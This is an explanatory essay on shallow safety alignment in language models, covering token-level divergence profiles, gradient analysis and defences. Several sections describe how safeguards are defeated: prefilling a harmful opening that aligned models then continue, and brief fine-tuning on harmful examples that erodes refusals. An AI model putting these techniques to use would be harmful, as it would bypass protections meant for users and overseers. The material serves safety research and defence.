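# Front-loaded alignment training and whether a language model can recover once its response drifts

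## How responses are generated and trained, and what the worry is

A language model is a neural network that takes text and estimates what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then train it again, on much less data, so that it answers questions, follows instructions, keeps a certain tone and declines some requests. This second stage is called alignment training. The model is called the base model before this stage and the aligned model after it.

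Some alignment training objectives put most of their signal on the first few words of a response, either by design or as a side effect. The worry is that if training barely affects the rest of the response, the model never learns to recover, so a response that starts badly or goes wrong halfway might continue that way.

### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model to get probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the program picks a special token that ends the response.

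A token's position is its place in the response, counted from the first token the model writes. The model chooses each token based on the prompt and the whole prefix, which is the part of the response already written. Ordinary generation cannot delete tokens, so the model can correct a bad sentence only by writing more after it. The model computes its next token the same way whether it or someone else wrote the prefix.

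The probability of a complete response is therefore a product with one factor per position. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) bases its analysis of alignment training on this rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each position.

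### How training changes the probabilities

A base model has learned only to predict the next token. The practical book *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a model continues a question when a user would want an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first correction. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gives to each token in the demonstrated response. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens of that response, never from text it wrote itself.

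Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described a well-known version for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3. After some supervised fine-tuning, people compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward usually covers the whole response. A response of perhaps several hundred tokens therefore gets a single number, which doesn't show how much each token contributed.

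*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. DPO also compares whole responses. It takes pairs of responses, one preferred and one not, and raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It measures both against a frozen reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

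Current training recipes are longer than this. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the result of many rounds of training. These can include reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answer, and distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of one or more teacher models. Here, "the aligned model" means the final model after all rounds of training.

RLHF and DPO both hold the model near its starting point while they change it. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

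KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. It is zero when P and Q agree exactly, and it grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q makes unlikely. The order matters, because KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) generally differ. In RLHF the model in training comes first and the reference model second, and a coefficient, β, sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Lambert writes of spending a "KL budget". The divergence between two models over whole responses is also a sum of divergences at single positions, averaged over the prefixes that the model in training would write. So one can ask at which positions training spent the budget.

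None of these methods trains position 1 separately from position 200. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes a certain first token more likely can also change what the model computes at every other position.

### A worked example of the worry

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain the worry by splitting a harmful answer to a harmful request after its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by suppressing the first token alone. In their extreme case, the first probability is zero and the second is one, so the model would never produce the first token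 itself but would always produce the rest if that token were supplied.

As an invented example, suppose the base model opens harmfully with probability 0.8 and, once it has, completes a harmful answer with probability 0.95, counting all possible wordings. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Alignment training cuts the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, so the probability falls to 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, less than one in a thousand. A tester who sends the request and reads the replies will probably conclude that the model is safe. But if the response already contains the harmful first token, the chance that the rest is harmful is still 0.95.

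By comparison, a model whose training lowered both factors, to 0.001 and 0.01, gives a harmful answer with probability 0.00001. In a thousand ordinary test runs, the tester should expect about one harmful answer from the model with the untouched second factor and almost certainly none from this one, a difference too small to notice. Ordinary testing therefore barely detects the difference that matters here, which is that after a harmful first token, the first model goes on to a harmful answer 95 times in a hundred and the second only once.

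If the only two outcomes at the first position are a harmful opening and a harmless one, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model there is about 1.6, using natural logarithms (about 5.0 in the reverse order). After the harmful opening, the divergence is zero at every later position. Alignment is called shallow when, as here, the aligned model's distribution differs from the base model's mainly at the first few positions. Qi and colleagues call alignment "deep" only if the model can recover from a harmful start.

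They also give a plausible reason why training might affect only the first factor. People hardly ever write demonstrations that begin to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write next.

Refusal is the standard test case in this literature, but the same arithmetic applies to other behaviors. For example, training could teach a model to start every solution with a careful plan while having little effect on what it does after the plan fails.

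### How a response leaves its course

Drift is any departure of a response from the behaviour the developers trained for, whether the model or someone else caused it. Recovery is a return to that behaviour within the same response or task.

The most direct cause of drift is an opening written by someone else. A prefill is a prefix that a user or developer supplies and that the model must continue as if it had written it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of product documentation, recommended prefills for skipping preambles and for enforcing a format such as JSON. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not support the feature, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent software. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the prefix. Researchers use prefills mainly to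 start a model at a chosen point in a response that has already drifted and measure what it does next.

A response can also drift without anyone interfering, because generation involves a random draw. A token with probability 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand responses. If the shallowly aligned model in the example received a million such requests, it would begin about a thousand responses harmfully and go on to give a harmful answer in about 950 of them.

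Long responses can go wrong more gradually. A model trains on correct prefixes, but in use it must continue from its own, which may contain mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described this mismatch in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and named it exposure bias. A mistake puts the model on a prefix unlike those in its training data, where another mistake may be more likely, so errors can compound. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the response's length. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) takes this bound from research on imitation learning.

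Researchers have disputed for years how much exposure bias matters in practice. The term refers only to the mismatch between the prefixes a model trained on and those it generates from, so a model can have exposure bias and still handle unfamiliar prefixes well. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether errors accumulate at all, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treated the problem as one of generalisation, or how well a model handles prefixes that were not in its training data. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) described the debate as still active and treated error accumulation as real enough to formalise.

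On-policy training, which uses responses the model itself generates, narrows the mismatch. Song and Zheng survey methods in which a teacher model gives guidance at the prefix where the student model went wrong. But on-policy training covers only the prefixes the model reaches, so a harmful opening that it writes once in a thousand responses will supply very little training data.

Finally, a response can start in a situation that has already gone wrong. In a conversation, the model's input includes the earlier turns. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools and acts on the results, also works from its past actions, the tools' output and any notes it has kept. Song and Zheng note that an agent's actions change the environment in which it makes later decisions. If it wrongly deletes a file at step 5, the file is still missing at step 40, however well its response at that step begins. A new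 turn may also help, because it has its own first position, where even shallow alignment is at full strength. Young mentions refusing in a later turn, after partly complying in an earlier one, as a kind of recovery that the single-response theory doesn't cover.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A training signal that falls mostly on early positions does not imply that the model changed mainly at those positions, and a change mainly at those positions does not imply that the model cannot recover once its response has drifted. These three claims are easy to confuse, but the first is about a training objective, the second about a pair of probability distributions, and the third about behaviour.

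Young proves, for a standard objective in an idealised setting, that positions after the point where the response's harmfulness is settled contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Young cautions that this result describes where training pressure falls, not where behaviour changes. Because all positions share the same weights, updates driven by early tokens also alter the model's predictions at later positions. Conversely, SFT has a loss term at every position but may change little at the later ones if the base model already gave those tokens a high probability.

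Shallow change also doesn't by itself imply failed recovery. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as shallow when the aligned model's distribution is close to that of the alignment data over the first few positions, and almost the same as the base model's beyond some later position. Neither condition concerns recovery, so the paper needs a separate assumption about the base model to conclude that recovery fails. This assumption, called autoregressive consistency, is that once a response is far enough along a harmful or harmless course, the base model continues it with high probability. That may well be true of many models and prompts. Where it is false and the base model would recover unaided, an aligned model that matches it will recover too.

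A large change at later positions is not evidence of recovery either. The aligned model might differ from the base model in tone or layout at position 100 and still finish the harmful answer. Young's analysis of shared weights predicts something close to this, with measurable divergence at late positions but almost no added tendency to recover.

Any claim about "later positions" also depends on the prefix. An aligned model receives different input at position 50 of a refusal than at position 50 of a harmful answer, and it can match its base model in one case and differ sharply in the other. Recovery is a matter of degree, since a model may recover from a short faulty prefix but not a long one, or in some samples but not others. Gradients and divergences can suggest where to look for a failure, but finding out whether the model recovers requires generating continuations from a faulty prefix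 and reading them.

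## Measuring where training changed the model, position by position

Anyone with the weights of a base model and its aligned version can measure where training changed the model. They can take a prompt and a fixed response, and compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. Where the probabilities match, training had little effect, at least on that text.

### The procedure

At position t, both models receive the prompt x and the first t − 1 tokens of the response, written y<t. Each model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is a single number. The tester repeats this for every response in a set and takes the average:

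D(t) = average of KL(aligned(· | x, y<t) ‖ base(· | x, y<t)) over all responses with at least t tokens

A plot of D(t) against t is a divergence profile. Because the tester already has the whole text, neither model has to generate anything, and a transformer can compute the distributions for all positions in one pass. The measurement therefore takes little compute. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the tester needs the full distributions, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide. All the profiles below come from open-weight models.

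Most later work refers to the profile in a paper that Qi and colleagues released in 2024 and formally published in 2025. To see how aligned models behave in the middle of a harmful answer, they used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to answer the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse. They then ran these answers through Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the aligned chat versions of both. In both pairs, the divergence between the base and aligned models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the aligned models predicted much the same next tokens as the base models.

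Qi and colleagues conclude that alignment used most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. This is slightly imprecise, because the budget in RLHF is an average over responses that the model writes during training, and an aligned model almost never writes these harmful answers. Their profile describes what the aligned model would do if it were already partway through one, which is more useful for judging recovery.

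### Choices that change the profile

At position 1 there is no prefix yet, so any set of responses to the same prompts gives the same value. From position 2 on, the choice of responses can determine the result. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares base and aligned models on responses that the aligned model wrote, and adds up the differences by token instead of by position. This is a sensible way to find the words an aligned model relies on when it refuses. But the aligned model's responses to harmful questions are mostly refusals, so the comparison contains almost no information about what the model would write after a harmful opening.

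The divergence also depends on which model comes first. Suppose that at some position inside a harmful answer, training raises the probability of a token that begins a refusal from 0.0001 to 0.05 and scales down all other probabilities by the same factor. The divergence is about 0.26 with the aligned model first and about 0.05 with the base model first. Putting the aligned model first gives more weight to tokens that training made likely, while the reverse order gives more weight to tokens that training suppressed. A tester looking for signs of recovery would therefore usually want the aligned model first.

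Some researchers use a symmetric measure instead, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. None of these measures has a sign, so they can't distinguish a shift towards refusal from a shift towards compliance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response.

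The chat template, meaning the special markers placed around each turn of a conversation in a chat model's input, can also affect the comparison. A base model may never have seen these markers, so if the tester includes them, part of the divergence at the first positions may come from the markers rather than from safety training. Leaving them out gives the aligned model an unfamiliar input instead, and using a different format for each model means the two no longer receive the same text.

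*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the input alone can change a model's output. It compared the same model with and without an added system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Although the weights were identical, the two output distributions diverged sharply at the first position and stayed apart throughout.

Averaging by position causes two further problems. Later positions include only the longer responses, so a change in the curve at position 200 may reflect which responses remain. Averaging also blurs changes that occur at different places in each response. A large change at the first token produces a tall peak because that token is always at position 1. If training also changed the model strongly at the start of every new paragraph, those changes would fall at position 43 in one response and 61 in another, and the average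 would show a low, flat line.

A profile on harmful text should also be compared with one on harmless text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens at each position that have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. In harmful contexts, the count was 45 at the first three positions and 35 from about the fifteenth on. In benign contexts, it was 30 and 25. The count fell with position in both cases, and most of it remained even when safety was not at issue. The paper also reports that alignment shifts stylistic and structural preferences across the whole vocabulary. One weakness of the count is that a token that lost almost no probability adds as much to it as one that lost nearly all.

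### Base models continue refusals too

Qi and colleagues' profile suggests that the aligned models' safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of their replies. Those tokens varied little on HEx-PHI, where Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested how much such an opening reduces harmful replies by itself. They gave the base models the same harmful instructions, wrote the start of a refusal for them, and let them continue. Without an opening, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies in 68.6% of cases and Gemma-7B in 85.4%. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. After "I apologize" alone, the rate was about 14% for both models, perhaps because an apology can lead to many things other than a refusal.

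These figures show only an absence of harmful answers, which doesn't establish that the model behaved well. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, so a reply in which a base model apologized and then drifted off topic would not count as harmful.

Still, the result explains how a model could look safe in ordinary tests after a very small change. The base model could already continue a refusal, so training only had to make it start one. The profile on harmful answers, where the later positions remained close to the base model, is evidence that training did no more than this, which the experiment doesn't show on its own.

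### Removing and protecting the first tokens

If alignment depends mostly on the opening of a response, changing that opening should undo the alignment quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also tracked the training at each token position. The aligned model gave the first tokens of the harmful answers a very low probability, so the loss and gradients were largest there. The divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model also grew fastest at these positions. They measured this divergence on responses written by the fine-tuned model, so its values are not comparable with those in the earlier profile.

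Harmless data had a milder version of the same effect. Ten steps of fine-tuning on a database-query task raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten steps on a summarization task raised it to 22.1%. Most of the increase came in these first ten steps, since more than 600 steps brought the rates only to 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the chat model had learned to open its answers to ordinary requests with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. The mismatch produced large gradients at the first positions, which may also have disturbed the refusal openings.

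The opposite experiment was to protect the first tokens while fine-tuning on the same harmful data. Qi and colleagues changed the loss so that the gradient for the token at position t has the weight

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ Δₜ), where Δₜ = log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y<t) − log π_new(yₜ | x, y<t)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so Δₜ is zero, the weight is one, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once the new model gives the demonstrated token a higher probability than the old model did, Δₜ is negative and the weight falls below one.

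They set β to 0.5 at position 1, to 2 at positions 2 to 5, and to 0.1 everywhere after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is about 0.48 at position 1, 0.02 at positions 2 to 5, and 0.89 at later positions. Training therefore slows on the first token, nearly stops on the next four, and continues almost as usual on the rest.

With this constraint, fine-tuning on the harmful examples left Llama-2-7B-Chat with a harmful-reply rate of 4.6%, against 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The effect came from the early positions. When Qi and colleagues used the weak value of 0.1 everywhere, the Llama rate was 86.2%. Using 2 everywhere lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then learned very little from fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. It solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and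 37.4% with the constraint mainly on the first five tokens.

The 4.6% also depended on Qi and colleagues raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the constrained model gave harmful replies in 29.1% of cases. This is because the formula's weight starts at one at every position, so a few full-sized steps can do much of the damage before the constraint takes effect. The warm-up alone doesn't protect the model, since ordinary fine-tuning with the same warm-up ended at 89.4%.

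The two experiments are good evidence that the first few tokens control how these models reply to a plain request, but weaker evidence about later positions. The constraint barely limited what the model could learn from the later parts of 100 harmful answers, and the test counted harmful replies when the model wrote its own opening. The model may have become more likely to complete a harmful answer that had already begun, which this test would not have detected.

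### Profiles of newer models

Llama-2 and Gemma-7B, which date from 2023 and early 2024, start answering immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes at great length, and whether it helps or refuses may be settled only hundreds of tokens into the response. Safety training might therefore change such a model later in the response, or more evenly across it. The measurements from 2026 are mixed, and each makes a slightly different comparison.

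Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found an early peak in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They gave one copy of the model an instruction meant to bring out safe behaviour and had a second copy, without the instruction, respond to 500 harmful requests. They then compared the two copies' predictions on those responses. The symmetric KL divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. Since both copies had the same weights, the divergence shows where a safety instruction would change the model's predictions, not where training changed them.

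Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of position from the effect of particular words. They took the ten tokens with the largest divergence and compared each with the level predicted by its position alone. Most of the divergence exceeded that level. The tokens included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", along with formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. Divergence may therefore peak early partly because such tokens usually occur early. If so, an objective that put extra weight on the first ten positions would be a rough way of putting weight on the words that matter.

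In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a very different profile for reasoning models that they trained for safety themselves. They first fine-tuned each model on responses that assess a request, identify and explain any harmful intent, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. The low divergence on general data makes it unlikely that training simply changed the model's style everywhere.

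However, Sun and colleagues do not state where the responses they scored came from. If the trained model generated them, high divergence throughout is unsurprising, because that model had learned to write a long safety analysis that the original model would not have produced. The profile would then provide little information about how the trained model behaves within a harmful answer, which is what Qi and colleagues measured.

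Because the opening of a response is important, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to begin each turn with a short assessment of the user's intent, then write a decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and only then reply. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the final turn of each conversation, where the attacker makes the harmful request. To isolate the effect of training, they compared the trained model with an untrained copy that had the same system prompt. The two models diverged throughout the assessment and most strongly near the decision, and the difference gradually disappeared afterwards.

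This fits what Ma and colleagues designed the training to do, but their choice of text makes the result hard to interpret. They scored the same continuation with every model, a direct answer that the original model had written without the special system prompt. This answer contains neither an assessment nor a decision. They used separate responses to work out where the decision would normally fall, and marked those positions on the plot. At position 20, they were therefore comparing two models that had received 19 tokens of a direct answer instead of the 19 tokens of assessment they would have in normal use. A profile measured on the trained model's own assessments would test their interpretation better. The starting models had also been through safety training, so the profile covers only what the extra training added.

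Divergence can be even across positions, at least with a method that doesn't generate tokens one at a time. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all positions of a response together at inference time, without any training. In the paper's example, the divergence from the initial response ended near 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones. But the example covers a single request and is not evidence of where a training objective would change the weights.

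None of these studies compares a recent reasoning model with its pretrained base on harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues did for two pairs of pretrained and released chat models. Their finding is solid for those two pairs, but a developer would have to measure whether it holds for a given 2026 model.

### What a profile cannot show

A low divergence at later positions may mean that the base model already behaved well there. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to each token of a written response, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions and then stayed high. A low divergence is harmless on a refusal, where training had little left to correct, but on a harmful answer it means that the aligned model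 has kept the base model's tendency to continue. The divergence curves for the two kinds of response could have the same height, so a profile is hard to interpret unless its author states which text it covers.

Even on harmful answers, a fairly low curve doesn't rule out recovery, because small changes at many positions can add up to a large change in behaviour. In the earlier example, training raised the chance of starting a refusal to 5% and the divergence was 0.26, which would look almost flat next to a first-position peak of several units. But if the chance were 5% at each of 50 successive positions, the model would break off the harmful answer at one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The constant rate is artificial, since real refusals probably cluster at the ends of sentences.

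A high curve can be just as misleading. Suppose a base model writes the next heading in plain text with probability 0.9 and in bold with probability 0.1, and training swaps these probabilities. The divergence at that position is about 1.76, nearly seven times the value for the 5% chance of refusing, even though the content of the answer might be the same.

An early peak also does not show that the model changed for the better. The definition of shallow alignment that Lyu and colleagues use also requires the aligned model to be close to the alignment data at the first positions, and a profile comparing the aligned model with the base model does not measure that closeness.

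Experiments by Ma and colleagues show that training changed what their models wrote after deciding whether to comply, although the divergence in the profile had faded by then. On 104 held-out harmful conversations, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with fixed text and let it write only the reply. When the text ended in a decision to refuse, even the untrained models replied safely every time, much as the base models of Qi and colleagues did after a refusal opening. When it ended in a decision to comply, the untrained models' safety fell sharply, while the trained models stayed far safer.

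That protection also varied between models. In another test, Ma and colleagues gave the models a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model remained much safer than its untrained copy when the supplied text was short, but its advantage shrank gradually as the text grew longer. The same training method improved Qwen3's safety only marginally.

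## Why ordinary objectives give later tokens little signal

Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO can all put most of their training signal on the first tokens of a response, even though none of them has a term that favours those tokens. One can check whether an objective does this by writing its gradient as a sum with one term per token position and examining what makes each term large or small.

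In all three methods, every term contains the vector

sₜ = ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y<t),

which statisticians call the score function. It is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log probability of token yₜ fastest. SFT adds up these vectors with equal weight. RLHF multiplies them by the reward for the whole response. DPO adds the vectors for the preferred response, subtracts those for the other response, and multiplies the result by a number that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two.

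The training data can also determine where the signal falls. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of responses that differ only in small details. Both responses have the same tokens after the same prefix until the first difference, so their vectors cancel exactly up to that point. For example, if a pair first differs at position 40, positions 1 to 39 get no signal.

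A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first token, so nothing cancels, but the shrinking multiplier can still weaken the signal at later positions. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and, with β = 0.1, falls to about 0.05 once training has widened the gap between the two log probabilities by 30. If a few opening tokens account for most of that gap, the later tokens lose most of their signal before their probabilities have changed much.

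### Young's derivation for RLHF

Young gives every complete response a harm score between 0 and 1 and studies training that minimises

λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL(P ‖ P_base).

E is the average over the model's own responses to a fixed prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty for harm relative to the penalty for divergence from the base model.

The derivation uses a forecast hₜ, the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens, if the model continues as usual. Before the model has written anything, h₀ is the average harm over all its responses. At the last token, the forecast equals the actual harm. The forecast already averages over whatever the model might write next, so the next token can raise or lower it, but the average change is zero. For example, if the forecast is 0.4, the next token might take it to 0 or to 0.8 with equal probability. A sequence with this property is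 called a martingale.

Write Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ for the change in the forecast at position t. The harm of a response is then its starting forecast plus all the changes:

Harm(y) = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of expected harm as the average of Harm(y) × (s₁ + … + sₙ). Substituting the sum for Harm(y) produces a product for every pair of positions, and most of these average to zero. A change in the forecast before position t is already fixed when the model chooses token t, and the score function averages to zero over that choice. A change after position t averages to zero given everything written up to t. Only the products from the same position remain:

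∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov(hₜ, sₜ | y<t) ]

The signal at a position is therefore the covariance between the forecast and the score function. It is large if some of the tokens the model might choose lead to much more harm than others, and zero if every possible token leaves the forecast the same.

The harm horizon is the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm of the whole response. Past this position, the forecast of harm is constant, so the covariance is zero and only the KL term still acts, pulling the model towards the base model.

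For less clear-cut cases, Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change in the forecast, Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]. These quantities add up to the total variance of the harm. If F is an upper bound on the average squared length of the score function, the gradient contribution at position t has length at most √(Iₜ F). Positions where the forecast barely changes therefore get very little signal.

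These results describe averages. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning multiplies every token's vector in a sampled response by the same reward, so tokens past the horizon do receive updates, but those updates cancel over many samples. An engineer who logged gradients by position would see noise at the late positions.

The derivation doesn't depend on harm, so Harm(y) could be any score of a whole response. If a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, one slip on the last line can change the forecast completely, so that position gets a strong signal. The horizon also depends on the scorer. Young notes that a reward model may have a horizon of its own as an artefact of its training. A reward model that judged mostly by the opening would produce an early horizon, while one that raised the harm score for each usable instruction would produce a later one.

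### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first marks either refusal or compliance, with probability one half each. If the response is harmful exactly when the first token marks compliance, the forecast probability of harm starts at 0.5, and the first token moves it to 0 or 1. The harm information is 0.5² = 0.25 at the first position and 0 at the second.

Now suppose the model complies half the time, and after compliance the second token makes the reply harmless with probability 0.2. The forecast of harm starts at 0.4, and the first token moves it to 0.8 if the model complies or to 0 if it refuses. Either way the forecast changes by 0.4, so the harm information at the first position is 0.16. After compliance, the second token moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0 with probability 0.2 or to 1 with probability 0.8, so the average squared change is also 0.16. Because the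 model complies only half the time, the harm information at the second position is 0.08.

If training then raises the chance of refusal to 99% without changing the chance of rescue, the second figure falls to 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016.

| Situation | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses half the time, no rescue possible | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refuses half the time, rescue one time in five | 0.16 | 0.08 |
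| Refuses 99% of the time, rescue one time in five | 0.0063 | 0.0016 |

The second token can lose its signal for two reasons. If no rescue is possible, the harm is already determined, so the choice of token makes no difference. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the second token still matters just as much after a compliant first token, but training almost never samples that prefix.

This difference matters for recovery. Once the harm is settled, changing course can't improve the score. But a response that could still end harmlessly has not passed its horizon, so the zero-gradient theorem, taken strictly, doesn't apply to it. An opening such as "Sure, here is" only makes harm likely, because the model usually goes on to comply. The exact horizon of a harmful answer may come hundreds of tokens later, once the response contains the dangerous details.

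Young describes shallow alignment as the optimal solution to standard objectives, which is right when earlier tokens have already determined the harm but not when a prefix is merely rare. The exact minimiser of Young's objective multiplies the base model's probability of each complete response by e^(−λ·Harm) and then rescales. If λ = 5 and the base model recovers one time in five after starting to comply, the optimal model recovers about 97% of the time, however rarely it starts to comply. In this case, a model that cannot recover has not been trained all the way to the optimum.

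How much training improves recovery depends on how often the model recovers to begin with. Suppose each of the two tokens has its own adjustable log-odds and training follows the exact harm gradient in small steps, with no KL term. A rescue rate that starts at 20% reaches about 67% by the time the model refuses 99% of requests, while one that starts at 0.1% is still about 0.1% at that point. The gradient on the second token is proportional to the chance that the model already writes the rescue, so reinforcement learning barely raises the rate when rescues are rare.

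Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem about whole responses in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If a model's responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if that reward is low. The result also holds for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. In the two-token example, the total variance of harm falls from 0.24 to about 0.008 when refusals reach 99%, so the prompt loses most of its signal, including at the first position.

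Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped. Demonstrations can teach a response that the model would almost never produce on its own. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on demonstrations for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached with demonstrations for all of them.

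### Shared weights and the missing measurement

Young's theorem shows at which positions training pushes the model to reduce harm. Inferring where the model changes takes further assumptions. If each position had its own parameters, then for small λ the KL divergence at position t would be at most proportional to λ²Iₜ, and close to zero past the horizon. Young takes this bound to explain the profile that Qi and colleagues measured.

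The match is less close than it appears, because Young's average, like the KL budget in RLHF, is computed over prefixes generated by the model being trained. In the example with 99% refusals, the average divergence at the second position would be small even if the model's behavior after compliance had changed completely, because only one prefix in a hundred is compliant.

In an appendix, Young replaces the separate parameters with a transformer's shared weights. For small λ, the shift in those weights depends on the sum of the gradients from every position, so later predictions change too. Young argues that these changes are incidental and have nothing to do with safety, and predicts that late in a harmful answer, the aligned model's distribution will differ from the base model's, but the two models will be about equally likely to start a refusal.

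The argument rests on a proof that past the horizon, the change in a token's log probability has zero covariance with expected harm. This holds because expected harm is constant there, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The proof would still hold if training had raised the chance of a refusal from 1% to 90%, so the prediction about recovery doesn't follow from it. There is some reason to expect the opposite, because the harmful request is still part of the input at position 50. An update that makes "I cannot" more likely at position 1 might therefore make it somewhat more likely at position 50 too.

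Testing the prediction requires measuring the divergence and the chance of a refusal on the same harmful prefixes, for both the base model and the aligned model. Young reports neither, and other studies provide only part of the evidence.

- *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. This fits the prediction that late positions change somewhat, but it doesn't show whether the change helps the model refuse.
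- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) started aligned models partway through harmful answers and found that refusals fell to near zero as the supplied text grew longer. The "base models" in this comparison are aligned models without the paper's added defence, so the result can't show whether alignment training had raised a still lower rate. A probe of the models' hidden states, the internal activations from which they compute the next token, still detected the harm in nearly every case. Information about harm was therefore present at late positions even where it hardly affected what the models wrote.

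The experiments by Ma and colleagues come closest to evidence against the prediction, because training on the models' own replies also made them safer after a supplied decision to comply. The test isn't clean, since the models could still refuse after that decision and may have written such decisions themselves early in training. Distillation on truncated responses gives more direct evidence of how training on early tokens affects later positions through shared weights.

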